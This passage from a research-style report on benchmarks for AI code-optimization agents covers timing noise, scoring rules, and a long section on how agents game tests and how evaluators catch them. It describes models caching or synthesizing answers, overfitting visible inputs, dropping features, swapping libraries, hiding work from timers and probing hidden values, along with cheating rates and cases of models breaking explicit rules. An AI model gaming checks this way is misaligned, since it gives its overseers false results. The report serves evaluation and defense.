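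SWE-Perf's result is due to small gains, not a strict scoring rule or unusually large noise. On 101 of the 138 tasks that ran, the median change was within 5 percentage points of zero, so the result on these tasks was not due to a single bad replay. SWE-Perf's results varied less across replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but the typical variation was still about 43 times the median gain, compared with 0.07 times on GSO and 0.04 times on SWE-fficiency.

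The SWE-Perf figures are not fully comparable with the others because SWE-Perf's score counts only the gain that a significance test supports. The actual gains may therefore be larger than 0.03%. A score that stays near zero also varies little, so the timings may be noisier than the figure of 1.4 points suggests.

All these patches had shown a supported gain above 5% when the benchmark was built. Chen and colleagues suspect that this threshold was too low and that the unit tests, which took only 0.28 seconds on average with the original code, did not exercise the optimized code enough. Selection may also have contributed, because He, Liu and colleagues used measured gains to narrow 102,241 proposed code changes down to 140 tasks, which favors patches whose timings happened to come out well.

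The original SWE-Perf paper reports an average gain of 10.85% for experts and 2.26% for the best agent. Most of the expert gains do not replicate across machines, so this gap is weak evidence of how far agents are behind experts.

### Variation between attempts by the same agent

Even when timing is exact, an agent may write a good patch on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Budanaz and colleagues measured this variation by giving two models the same four kernels 20 times each under identical conditions. They did this at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

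On one kernel, Qwen3.8-27B used four algorithms over its attempts. At the higher temperature, its speedups ranged from 0.51 (about half the original speed) to 100. At temperature zero, they still ranged from 1.8 to 11. The spread was much smaller on a machine learning kernel whose baseline already ran in parallel. Budanaz and colleagues think the parallel baseline left the agents with only fine-tuning of the code to do.

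This variation limits the differences a benchmark can detect. Budanaz and colleagues estimate that, with one attempt on each of 40 kernels, they could reliably detect a difference between two setups only if one produced programs at least 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the other's. Many leaderboard results also come from one attempt per task. Timing those patches more carefully would not show whether the agent would do as well on another attempt.

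Changing machines mattered less in this benchmark. Among the agents' programs without device-specific code, 93% to 99% were still correct on a second machine. The speedups also ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. Large speedups can therefore persist on different hardware, as they mostly did on SWE-fficiency.

### Two leaderboards, two rankings

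When Chen and colleagues collected their data in April 2026, eight models had public results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, all obtained with a harness called OpenHands. The two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models in opposite orders. GPT-5, for example, is seventh on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency.

The disagreement could come from the tasks or from the scoring. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency patches by GSO's method, which counts the tasks on which an agent reached the expert's speed. The number of pairs ranked differently from GSO fell from 9 to 6, so the scoring rule accounts for part of the disagreement. When they instead applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results, the new ranking disagreed with SWE-fficiency's own on 11 pairs, more than the original 9, which suggests that SWE-fficiency's rule itself makes rankings unstable.

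GSO's rule has a different weakness. A patch passes only if it reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed, so a little noise can change the result for a patch near that threshold. GSO also publishes success rates at other thresholds.

GSO has 102 tasks, so each is worth about one percentage point. GPT-5.2's score of 27.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's 26.5% differ by one task. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. The top three scores from July 2026 are within 4 points of each other, which is too close to rank them.

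### How one task can halve a score

One very low ratio can pull down SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean even when there are many tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100, and an agent matches the expert on 99 of them, for a ratio of 1. On the last task, its program runs at only a hundredth of the speed of the expert's, for a ratio of 0.01. The harmonic mean is

$$\frac{100}{99 \times \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.01}} = \frac{100}{99 + 100} \approx 0.50$$

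Suppose an agent's code matches the speed of the expert's on 99 of 100 tasks and runs at one hundredth of that speed on the other. The ordinary average of the speed ratios would be 0.99 and the geometric mean 0.95. But if every task takes one second with the expert's patch, the expert's versions finish in 100 seconds and the agent's in 199, so the agent's are about half as fast overall.

Raising the worst ratio from 0.01 to 0.02 would lift the score to 0.67, and doubling the speed of the agent's programs on all the other 99 tasks would lift it by about the same amount.

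If an expert made a program 100 times faster and the agent left it unchanged, the ratio is 0.01, so a ratio that low doesn't necessarily mean the agent made anything slower. The largest expert speedup in SWE-fficiency is about 249,000 times, and an agent that made that program 100 times faster would still get the minimum ratio of 0.001. The few tasks with very large expert speedups can therefore dominate the score of any agent that misses the improvement.

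Chen and colleagues found that the worst 10 of the 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each model's score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 carried 33.6%. By the formula, leaving out that task would raise the model's score from 0.225 to about 0.34. Because a few tasks carry so much weight, one lucky or unlucky attempt can change a score more than the number of tasks suggests.

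There are good reasons to use a harmonic mean. Ma and colleagues cite work on computer performance that recommends it for averaging speedups. In a February 2026 blog post, before the audit, Ma and Reddi also argued that a pass-or-fail score is unsuitable because an agent's 1.1-fold speedup could count as a success even when the expert achieved a tenfold one. A severe penalty for one very slow function may be right for a widely used library, where such a function can cause serious trouble.

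Shetty and colleagues also chose a harmonic mean after comparing several alternatives, but GSO uses it only within a task. One very bad result can make an agent fail that task, but it doesn't affect the results of its other tasks.

### What happens with a smaller penalty

SWE-fficiency's scoring rule rewards beating an expert much less than it penalizes falling far behind. For each task, the rule divides 1 by the ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's and adds the result to the score's denominator, so a larger result lowers the score. Matching the expert adds 1. An infinitely fast program would add 0, which is only 1 less, while a program at the minimum ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000, which is 999 more.

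Chen and colleagues tested a minimum ratio of 0.5, up from the original value, which limits the penalty to 1, equal to the largest possible reward. Six of the eight models changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | Rank with smaller penalty | Official score | Score with smaller penalty | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 |
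| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.106 | 0.818 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 |

With the smaller penalty, the top four models are in the same order as on GSO, and the two rankings disagree on 3 pairs instead of 9. Chen and colleagues argue that the order of the models depends on how much one bad task can count. They do not propose 0.5 as the correct minimum.

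The scores change even more than the ranks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a median ratio of 1.006, so it roughly equaled the experts on a typical task. Its official score is only 0.155 because that score depends almost entirely on the tasks where it did very badly. The median doesn't show those failures, so readers need both numbers to understand how the model performed.

Chen and colleagues recommend that benchmark reports identify the tasks whose speedups hold across machines and show how much each task contributes to the score. They also want evaluators to choose an averaging rule that fits the intended use, such as one with a strong penalty where the worst case matters most. The benchmarks' developers do not seem to have replied publicly. Shetty and colleagues' news list for GSO had no entry about the audit as of late August 2026.

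### Tasks that at least one agent has solved

The audit by Chen and colleagues also examined how much of GSO and SWE-fficiency is still unsolved, by comparing patches from ten public submissions on the 450 tasks that had met the original rules in every replay. Every task had at least one correct patch, and 449 had one that was faster than the base program. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks (85%).

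On the other 66 tasks, the best patch usually came close to the expert's speedup, with a median of 85% of it on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In 32 cases it used the same broad kind of optimization as the expert, such as a better algorithm. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often find a useful idea but do not apply it widely or carefully enough.

The 85% figure combines the best results of ten submissions, chosen after the evaluators had seen the scores, so it does not describe what any one agent can do. None of the eight models in the table beat the expert on more than 259 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks.

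Picking the best of ten patches also favors lucky timings. If a patch is exactly as fast as the expert's, noise will make it look faster about half the time, so at least one of ten such patches would almost certainly look faster. Noise can also make a patch that matches the expert's look slower, and on 27 of the 57 unsolved SWE-fficiency tasks the best patch was within 10% of the expert's speedup.

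## How do agents exploit the tests, and how often?

Some large speedups come from agents exploiting the tests. Published rates of exploitation range from under 1% of runs to almost three quarters of results, because the models, tasks and definitions differ so much.

### Kinds of exploitation

A model that should write a new kernel may call an existing library instead. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found models doing this on KernelBench, and also found models that wrote a kernel but never used it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes versions that are harder to spot. In one, the library computes the answer and the new kernel only copies it. In another, the kernel runs but the program ignores its output. Such code usually runs at about the library's speed, but even a tiny measured gain counts toward fast_1.

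An agent can also store the expected answers. Lin and colleagues saw agents compute a result once, during the correctness check, and then return the saved copy during the timed run. Other agents work out what the test expects without doing the computation, which Cui and colleagues call answer synthesis. For example, if a test fills a dictionary with values that follow a simple pattern, a lookup function could calculate each value from its key without the dictionary storing anything. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a different kind of task, in which an agent that had to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that recognized memorized test inputs.

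Code can be fitted to the visible inputs without storing any answers. In one GSO task, the agent had to speed up a library that fetches rows of data, and fetches them much faster when they are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the check for consecutive rows take almost no time by looking at only the first, middle and last row numbers. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes that check, so the library returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, which almost never trigger the error.

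Dropping a feature can also save time. A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, by deleting the code that registers new data types. Creating a type became almost instant, but users could no longer save objects of that type with Python's standard method, which no test covered.

Finally, an agent can interfere with the timing or the evaluation. Lin and colleagues found kernels that moved work to parts of the GPU that the timer didn't measure, and others that delayed the arithmetic until timing had ended. On a GSO task, OpenAI's o3 added a startup file that made Python load a different copy of the NumPy library, containing o3's own fast function. As a result, the tests never ran the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

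### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case dates from February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system used language models to write kernels for KernelBench tasks and kept the fastest as starting points for further attempts. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations.

Programmers on X soon reran some of the published kernels. One that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was about three times slower in their tests. It seemed to return memory that still held the reference program's answer, so it passed the correctness check without doing the computation.

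Sakana then confirmed that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It also confirmed that the system had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, made its evaluation code more robust and began revising its paper. The Stanford lab later listed the same memory exploit among the common ones on KernelBench.

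A model can exploit a test without intending to cheat. A search that tries thousands of kernels and keeps the fastest will favor any kernel whose measured time is falsely low, even if the model wrote it by mistake.

### Exploits on GSO

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) introduced HackDetector, an automated check for exploits in GSO patches. For each patch, the system gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric for distinguishing real improvements from gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 classifies the patch several times independently. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the share of verdicts that agree with it is the confidence. If four of five verdicts are "exploit", the patch gets that label with a confidence of 0.8.

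On average, the detector labeled 30% of a model's attempts as exploits. Correctness tests caught some of these, but 18% of attempts were exploits that passed. The figure for o3 was as high as 30%, or about 31 of GSO's 102 tasks.

Most of these exploits did not earn a high score. Depending on the model, flagged patches reached 95% of the expert's speed on only 1% to 5% of tasks, which is one to five tasks per model. Removing them still changed the leaderboard, because losing two or three tasks matters a lot when a model solves only a few. o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth.

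These rates depend on GPT-5's judgment. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which shows how often it raises false alarms but not how many exploits it misses. Majority voting reduces the randomness in the verdicts but can't remove a bias they all share. GPT-5 was also one of the models under review.

### The PERFOPT-Bench audit

In the first round of tests by Cui and colleagues, a few agents had speedups far above what the team could explain by ordinary optimization, including 108, 110 and 493 times. The largest speedup that passed their checks was 23.5 times. The team read the records of the suspicious runs and found seven cases of exploitation. They discarded those results and, except for the climate model, tested the agents again with a task description that explicitly ruled out such shortcuts.

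| Program | Agent | Shortcut | Speedup in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text processor | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Answer synthesis | 11.9 |
| Text processor | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Answer synthesis, altered output | 10.3 |
| `build_perf` | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Skipping required work | 1.1 |
| `build_perf` | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Skipping required work | 1.2 |
| Sparse solver | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Answer synthesis | 13.1 |
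| Sparse solver | Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode | Answer synthesis | 1.0 |
| Climate model | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Swapping a compiled file | Result discarded |

The sparse solver (a program for large systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero) gives the clearest comparison. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 independently found the same shortcut. Under the new rules, GPT-5.5 made the program 13 times faster by legitimate means, while Kimi K2.6 made no improvement. The first score had therefore hidden a large difference in ability.

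Cui and colleagues found seven exploits among 84 combinations of agent and task, but they do not present this 8% as an exploit rate. They looked mainly at extreme results, so they could have missed a shortcut that produced a believable twofold speedup, and a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases. They found no comparable exploits in the runs they read from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. These models may be less inclined to cheat, or they may not have found the shortcuts.

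### Gains that disappear on held-out tasks

Another way to measure exploitation is to check whether the improvement carries over to held-out tests, regardless of how the code works. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, applies this method to thousands of runs with three frontier models in five agent configurations. The agent could measure its progress only on a public set of tasks (the proxy), while the researchers also scored its code on a held-out set.

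In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations, the public score improved but the held-out score did not. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm contest problems. Such cases were also more common in longer runs, rising from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100.

These rates are much higher than HackDetector's partly because the definition is broader. An agent that stores the answers gets a gain on the public set only, but so does one that innocently tunes its code to the inputs it can see. Lucky timings can have the same effect. The study is good evidence that a speedup on visible tests often doesn't generalize, but weaker evidence of how often agents deliberately cheat.

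The increase over time fits both readings. Agents tend to find the easy, real improvements first, and each further step gives them another chance to find an exploit or overfit the public tasks. Longer runs can therefore make a benchmark score less trustworthy even as it rises.

### What newer models do

In June 2025, METR reported that o3 often exploited the scoring on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that includes some performance tasks. In an independent rerun, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer gave o3 the RE-Bench task of optimizing a training program. An AI judge found that o3 had exploited the scoring in all 10 runs.

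Models from late 2026 vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker covers 20 models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for several that the tracker's front page does not show.

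| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The results are still too imprecise for small differences between neighboring models to mean much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

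The tracker does not specifically test performance engineering, and Gray Swan's summary does not identify any of the 25 scenarios as a performance task. The tracker's definition of cheating also covers more than exploiting tests. In the example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of compiled files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This met the goal at someone else's expense, but it did not involve a false speedup. A model with a low score might still exploit a timing script, because the opportunities to cheat are different.

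### Why agents exploit tests

Reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, is a likely cause of these exploits. If an automatic test sets the score, training strengthens both good work and tricks that earn a high score without it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists six kinds of exploit that appeared when GPT-5 was trained this way on kernel tasks.

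A comparison of two related DeepSeek models also suggests that reinforcement learning makes cheating more common. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning, exploited tests in 13.9% of episodes on a set of agent tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6%. The models' training differs in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Frequent cheating isn't inevitable with reinforcement learning, since OpenAI also uses it and GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. What a developer rewards and how well it catches exploits during training probably matter more than whether it uses reinforcement learning.

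Difficulty is a second explanation: an agent that can't find a real improvement has more reason to look for a false one. Zhao and colleagues tested this indirectly with 30 tasks in which agents build software from scratch, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests check each feature separately, and held-out tests check combinations of the same features. The difference between the two pass rates is what they call the reward hacking gap:

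$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Almost every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on visible and held-out tests was larger for bigger projects. For tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, the worst gap was 21 percentage points. For those with more than 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because a program passed all the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving agents more steps did not reliably close the gap.

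Despite its name, the "reward hacking gap" doesn't always come from reward hacking. An agent that memorizes the visible tests has a large gap, but so does one that honestly fails to make the parts of a big program work together. Size also explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Still, Zhao and colleagues show that hard tasks make visible scores misleading, whatever the agent was trying to do.

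The PERFOPT-Bench cases are more direct evidence, but they are mixed. Kimi K2.6 found no legitimate speedup on the sparse solver, which fits the idea that agents cheat when they are stuck. GPT-5.5 cheated on the same program even though it was capable of a 13-fold speedup, probably because cheating was an easier way to get a high score. The `build_perf` task had little room for improvement, so the agents may have had no honest way to get an impressive result.

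Agents also learn to cheat from their teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did.

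Most agents still copied a cheat when Vaid changed only its label from accepted to rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

This could matter for systems like Sakana's, which show the model its best earlier programs and ask for better ones. If one of those programs contains an exploit, it serves as an example for every later attempt. The high starting rate of 33% also suggests that the instructions matter, since Vaid's agents had been told that passing the visible tests was enough.

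### Cheating or ambiguity?

In many of these cases, the agent arguably did what the evaluator literally asked. Tuning a program for a benchmark is a reasonable response to a task that asks for speed on that benchmark. Human engineers do something similar when they profile a program on its usual workload and optimize for what they find. Cui and colleagues accept that specializing for a fixed workload can be sound engineering. They judge an optimization by whether the same idea would still help if someone replaced the benchmark's data with equivalent data.

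That test settles most of the cases above. Saved answers are useless for new inputs, and hiding a kernel's work from the timer doesn't make it faster. But some patches are hard to classify. On another GSO task, GPT-5 had to speed up NumPy's exponential function. It replaced the calculation with a lookup table of answers for all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers. The table works for any 16-bit input, not just the ones in the tests, and lookup tables are a respectable optimization. Shetty and Jain call the patch an exploit because it puts a wrapper in front of NumPy's public function, speeds up only the default case that some tests use, and loses other normal behavior of the function. Another reviewer might consider it a clumsy but honest optimization.

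The patch that checks for consecutive rows is wrong because it can return the wrong data. A reader of the code can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the check was unsafe and relied on the tests to miss it, or wrote an overconfident shortcut, as people also do.

If ambiguous instructions were the main cause, a clear rule should nearly eliminate the behavior. GSO's prompt required agents to keep the software functionally equivalent, so the deleted feature in Pydantic is hard to blame on unclear instructions. In the RE-Bench rerun, clarifying the instructions did not help. After seeing signs that o3 was aware it was being evaluated, the engineer tried a more situational instruction, and exploitation fell from 10 of 10 runs to 3 of 10. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs, but it comes from one model on one task. The wording of a prompt can change the behavior,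 though the most obvious wording may not work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested newer models on a larger scale, though on cybersecurity rather than performance tasks. The agents had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. AISI counted a run as cheating if the agent went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, such as attacking a system that was not a target. Every model did this at least once. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results (茄子, 2026). The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

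AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. The rates also include failed attempts, so they do not measure how often cheating would have changed a score.

Ambiguous rules can't explain all of the cheating, because some models understood the rules they broke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Still, at least 85% of each model's runs showed no detected cheating, and in six of the seven PERFOPT-Bench cases the agents produced a valid result once the task description ruled out the shortcuts. A plain rule seems to prevent much of the test exploitation, but an evaluator can't assume that an agent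 will follow it.

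## How can evaluators catch or prevent false speedups?

Since a rule against cheating doesn't stop every agent, evaluators also try to build harnesses in which it fails. They isolate the agent's code, test it on new inputs, control the state of the machine and compare the measured time with the fastest time the hardware allows. They then use programs, language models and experts to check the code for exploits. Each defense misses some exploits, so the stricter benchmarks combine several.

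### Removing flawed tasks

A good harness can't fix a flawed task. For example, if the correct output is nearly the same for every input, a program that returns a constant will pass no matter how carefully the evaluator times it.

Sakana AI, whose AI CUDA Engineer had exploited KernelBench, later measured how much the benchmark's flaws can inflate a score. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their kernel-writing system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they judged flawed. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding a task also removes any real improvement on it, so 1.49 is not an exact correction, but much of the apparent gain evidently came from the flaws.

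The robust-kbench benchmark tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, whereas KernelBench uses one setting per task. It also times kernels by more than one method and collects profiler data, so an exploit that distorts one measurement may show up in another.

### Isolating the agent's code

SOL-ExecBench runs submissions in a sandbox, a closed environment for untrusted code. Each submission runs in its own process, which the harness stops after 300 seconds, so it can't affect later submissions. A separate process also normally prevents a kernel from reading memory that the reference program left behind. Sakana's best-known false speedup seems to have come from reading such memory.

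The agent's code can still sometimes modify the timing functions, and some agents replaced the function that reports elapsed time. The sandbox therefore checks that these functions have the same memory addresses before and after the run. It also counts threads, waits for the GPU to finish all its work before stopping the clock, and rejects outputs that are only placeholders for a later computation. It bans extra streams, which are separate queues of GPU work, because a timer that measures one stream misses work on another.

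Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions from their own optimizing agents, or 14.5% of the total. These were the most common reasons:

| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | Checking the functions' memory addresses |
| Moving work to another stream | 100 | Ban on extra streams |
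| Returning saved answers | 67 | Copying inputs to new addresses, model judge |

Isolation does not stop a patch from changing what the process loads, as o3's startup file did on GSO. The sandbox also has to control which hardware a program can access. On HPCAgent-Bench, a check on device use flagged two programs for CPU-only tasks that secretly loaded code onto the GPU and did the computation there.

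### Fresh inputs

Grading on new inputs makes most saved answers useless. HPCAgent-Bench, which Budanaz and colleagues released in October 2026 with 722 kernels, generates its test data from two secret seeds (starting numbers for a random number generator). The agent can ask a separate program, the judge, for a score on inputs from the first seed while it works, but the final grade uses inputs from the second. The judge returns only a speedup, never the program's output, and it changes the inputs between timed runs.

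When Budanaz and colleagues relaxed these rules, agents took advantage. With fixed inputs, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that added up a list of numbers and saved the result for reuse. The program scored a speedup of 5,309x, but only 20x on new inputs.

In another run, the same model tried to use timing to extract hidden information. The best algorithm depended on two values that the agent couldn't see. It sent the judge code that paused for a time calculated from those values, so that it could work them out from the reported speedup. This didn't help, because the final grade used different inputs. The agent's final program scored about 1.

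Testing on fresh inputs is less effective if the agent can predict their pattern. One task was to find the first number in a list above a given threshold. The agent could read the program that generated sample lists, which always put the only match between 40% and 70% of the way through. In 12 of the 36 final answers, the code searched that stretch first, so it would return the wrong number if an earlier match existed. The judge caught these answers because its hidden generator also adds an earlier match. All 12 would have passed a test that used new lists from the visible generator.

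Tests must also allow small numerical differences, because doing the same arithmetic in another order changes the rounding. To see what this lets through, Budanaz and colleagues corrupted correct outputs in 17 ways. Their tolerance accepted up to 2.1% of the wrong outputs on simple loops and up to 7.0% on scientific programs. Adding a check on the total error cut the rate for scientific programs to at most 3.2%.

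Tests that use ordinary random numbers may miss failures at extreme values. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system whose kernels ranked first on three of SOL-ExecBench's four leaderboards in November 2026. One early kernel was 1.62 times as fast as the baseline and correct for every input size, but extreme inputs produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format. The team replaced it with a kernel that ran at about half the baseline's speed.

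### Cache clearing, clock speeds and repeated runs

Evaluators usually time a program many times, and data left over from one run can speed up the next. Before every timed run, SOL-ExecBench's harness clears the GPU's cache by filling 256 MB of memory with zeros. It also copies the inputs to a new location, because some agents had used memory addresses to recognize inputs they had already processed.

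The harness locks the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz, which prevents accidental errors more than cheating. Qu and colleagues let their own GPUs run at up to 1,965 MHz, where their kernels looked about 19% faster than on the official site.

Clearing the hardware cache doesn't remove answers that a program has saved in ordinary memory. SWE-fficiency starts a new process for each evaluation but runs the workload many times inside it, so a patch can compute the answer once and reuse it. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) gave an agent timing feedback on 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. The agent reached at least 95% of the expert's speedup on 62 of them, but 18 of those 62 patches were flagged as exploits, and 14 of the 18 saved results or kept some other state between runs.

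Deng and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a script that timed only the first run. Flagged patches fell from 18 to 3, while unflagged successes went from 44 to 46, so the change removed most of the false speedups without reducing the number of real ones. Timing a single run is noisier, but the added variation averaged under 3% of the running time. This method still misses answers written into the code, and it penalizes legitimate programs that need a slow setup step before they become fast.

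### Automatic code checks

Some exploits leave recognizable traces in the code. HPCAgent-Bench flags programs that pause, read a timer, open files or load other code while running. SWE-fficiency looks for stack introspection, in which a program checks which function called it. An agent can use this to run a correct version during the correctness test and a faster, wrong one during timing.

These checks are easy to run and apply the same rule to every submission, but they find only what their designers thought to look for. Some SOL-ExecBench submissions contained precompiled machine code hidden in text strings, where a check of the source code couldn't detect it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that new exploits appear after evaluators patch the known ones, and the new ones are often harder to detect. Amazon's team had to add checks during its run for the same reason.

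Formal verification tries to prove that a program has a certain property instead of searching for suspicious patterns. Qu and colleagues found no tool that could handle some important operations on Nvidia's newest GPUs, and the best candidate covered only about 16% of their problems. *KernelArmor* (2026) uses verification more narrowly, to find memory errors and conflicts between threads. In tests on 740 implementations, including many from KernelBench and SOL-ExecBench, it found a high rate of potential bugs in kernels written by agents. But a kernel without memory errors can still return a saved answer instead of computing it.

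### Limits from the hardware

A measured time below the hardware bound is a sign that something is wrong. To allow for error, Budanaz and colleagues' harness flags a time only if it is less than half the minimum transfer time. It also flags speedups above 2,000x on a CPU or 16,000x on a GPU.

This check can expose an exploit even if nobody knows how it works. It catches skipped work, hidden work and broken timers if the result is impossibly fast, but it misses moderate exaggeration. According to reference figures on the SOL-ExecBench site, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the benchmark's first two groups of tasks. An exploit that made a twofold speedup look fivefold on a typical task in those groups would therefore stay well within the limit.

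A time below the lower bound can also mean that the bound is wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate the bound from the size of the inputs, not their values, but a kernel may legitimately skip some of the work if the data contain many repeated numbers. They therefore treat a time below the bound as a reason to review both the kernel and the bound.

### Language models as judges

Evaluators can use a language model to look for exploits that no fixed rule describes. SOL-ExecBench uses one to read every submission, and GSO uses one to adjust its leaderboard scores.

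Deng and colleagues compared GSO's model judge with SWE-fficiency's check for stack introspection. SWE-fficiency's check alone missed common exploits, especially saving results inside the timing loop, which GSO's judge was better at catching. They combined the two because the simpler check still caught stack introspection.

The judge also detected several other kinds of exploit. One patch to Matplotlib, a plotting library, postponed a rotation until another function needed the result, which never happened in the timed workload. A patch to xarray, a library for labeled data, formatted only the first and last rows of very large arrays. The existing tests missed this because the shortcut applied only to arrays as large as those in the timed workload.

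The combined detector's effect on scores varied by model. With Deng and colleagues' full workflow, GPT-5.1's success rate on the SWE-fficiency tasks fell from 75% to 74%, while Kimi-K2's fell from 46% to 32%.

Model judges also flag legitimate optimizations. In *KernelBench-Verified*, manual review cleared two of six kernels that the judges had flagged. Both hard-coded a dimension from the task, as a human engineer would also do, to let the compiler produce faster instructions. The judges had required the code to work for arbitrary inputs, a stricter rule than the benchmark's. It is also unclear whether saving results should count as a false speedup, since it could help someone who repeats the same call many times but not someone who calls the function once.

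A missed exploit is harder to notice than a false alarm. If the judge and the agent are similar models, the judge may accept the same bad argument that led the agent to write the code.

In 2025, models struggled to spot even ordinary mistakes in kernels. Lange and colleagues tuned model verifiers on sets of 30 kernels, balanced between correct and incorrect ones. The verifiers were right 82% of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. Guessing would score about 50%. Newer models may do much better, and these verifiers were looking for mistakes, not cheating. Lange and colleagues used the verifiers to choose which kernels to test on a GPU, so wrong judgments mattered little, but an evaluator who relies on a model for the final verdict has no later test to catch its errors.

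### Expert review

Experts can question whether a program follows the purpose of the task, but they can't read all the code. The median kernel from Amazon's system has about 7,000 lines, and Qu and colleagues say their agents write code faster than a person could audit it.

Evaluators reserve human review for suspicious or important results. Lin and colleagues require it before a kernel becomes a new baseline, because an exploit in the baseline would distort every later score. The Stanford lab recommends inspecting high-scoring outputs even after all the automatic checks. HPCAgent-Bench sent only 54 of its 10,633 graded submissions to manual inspection, about 1 in 200.

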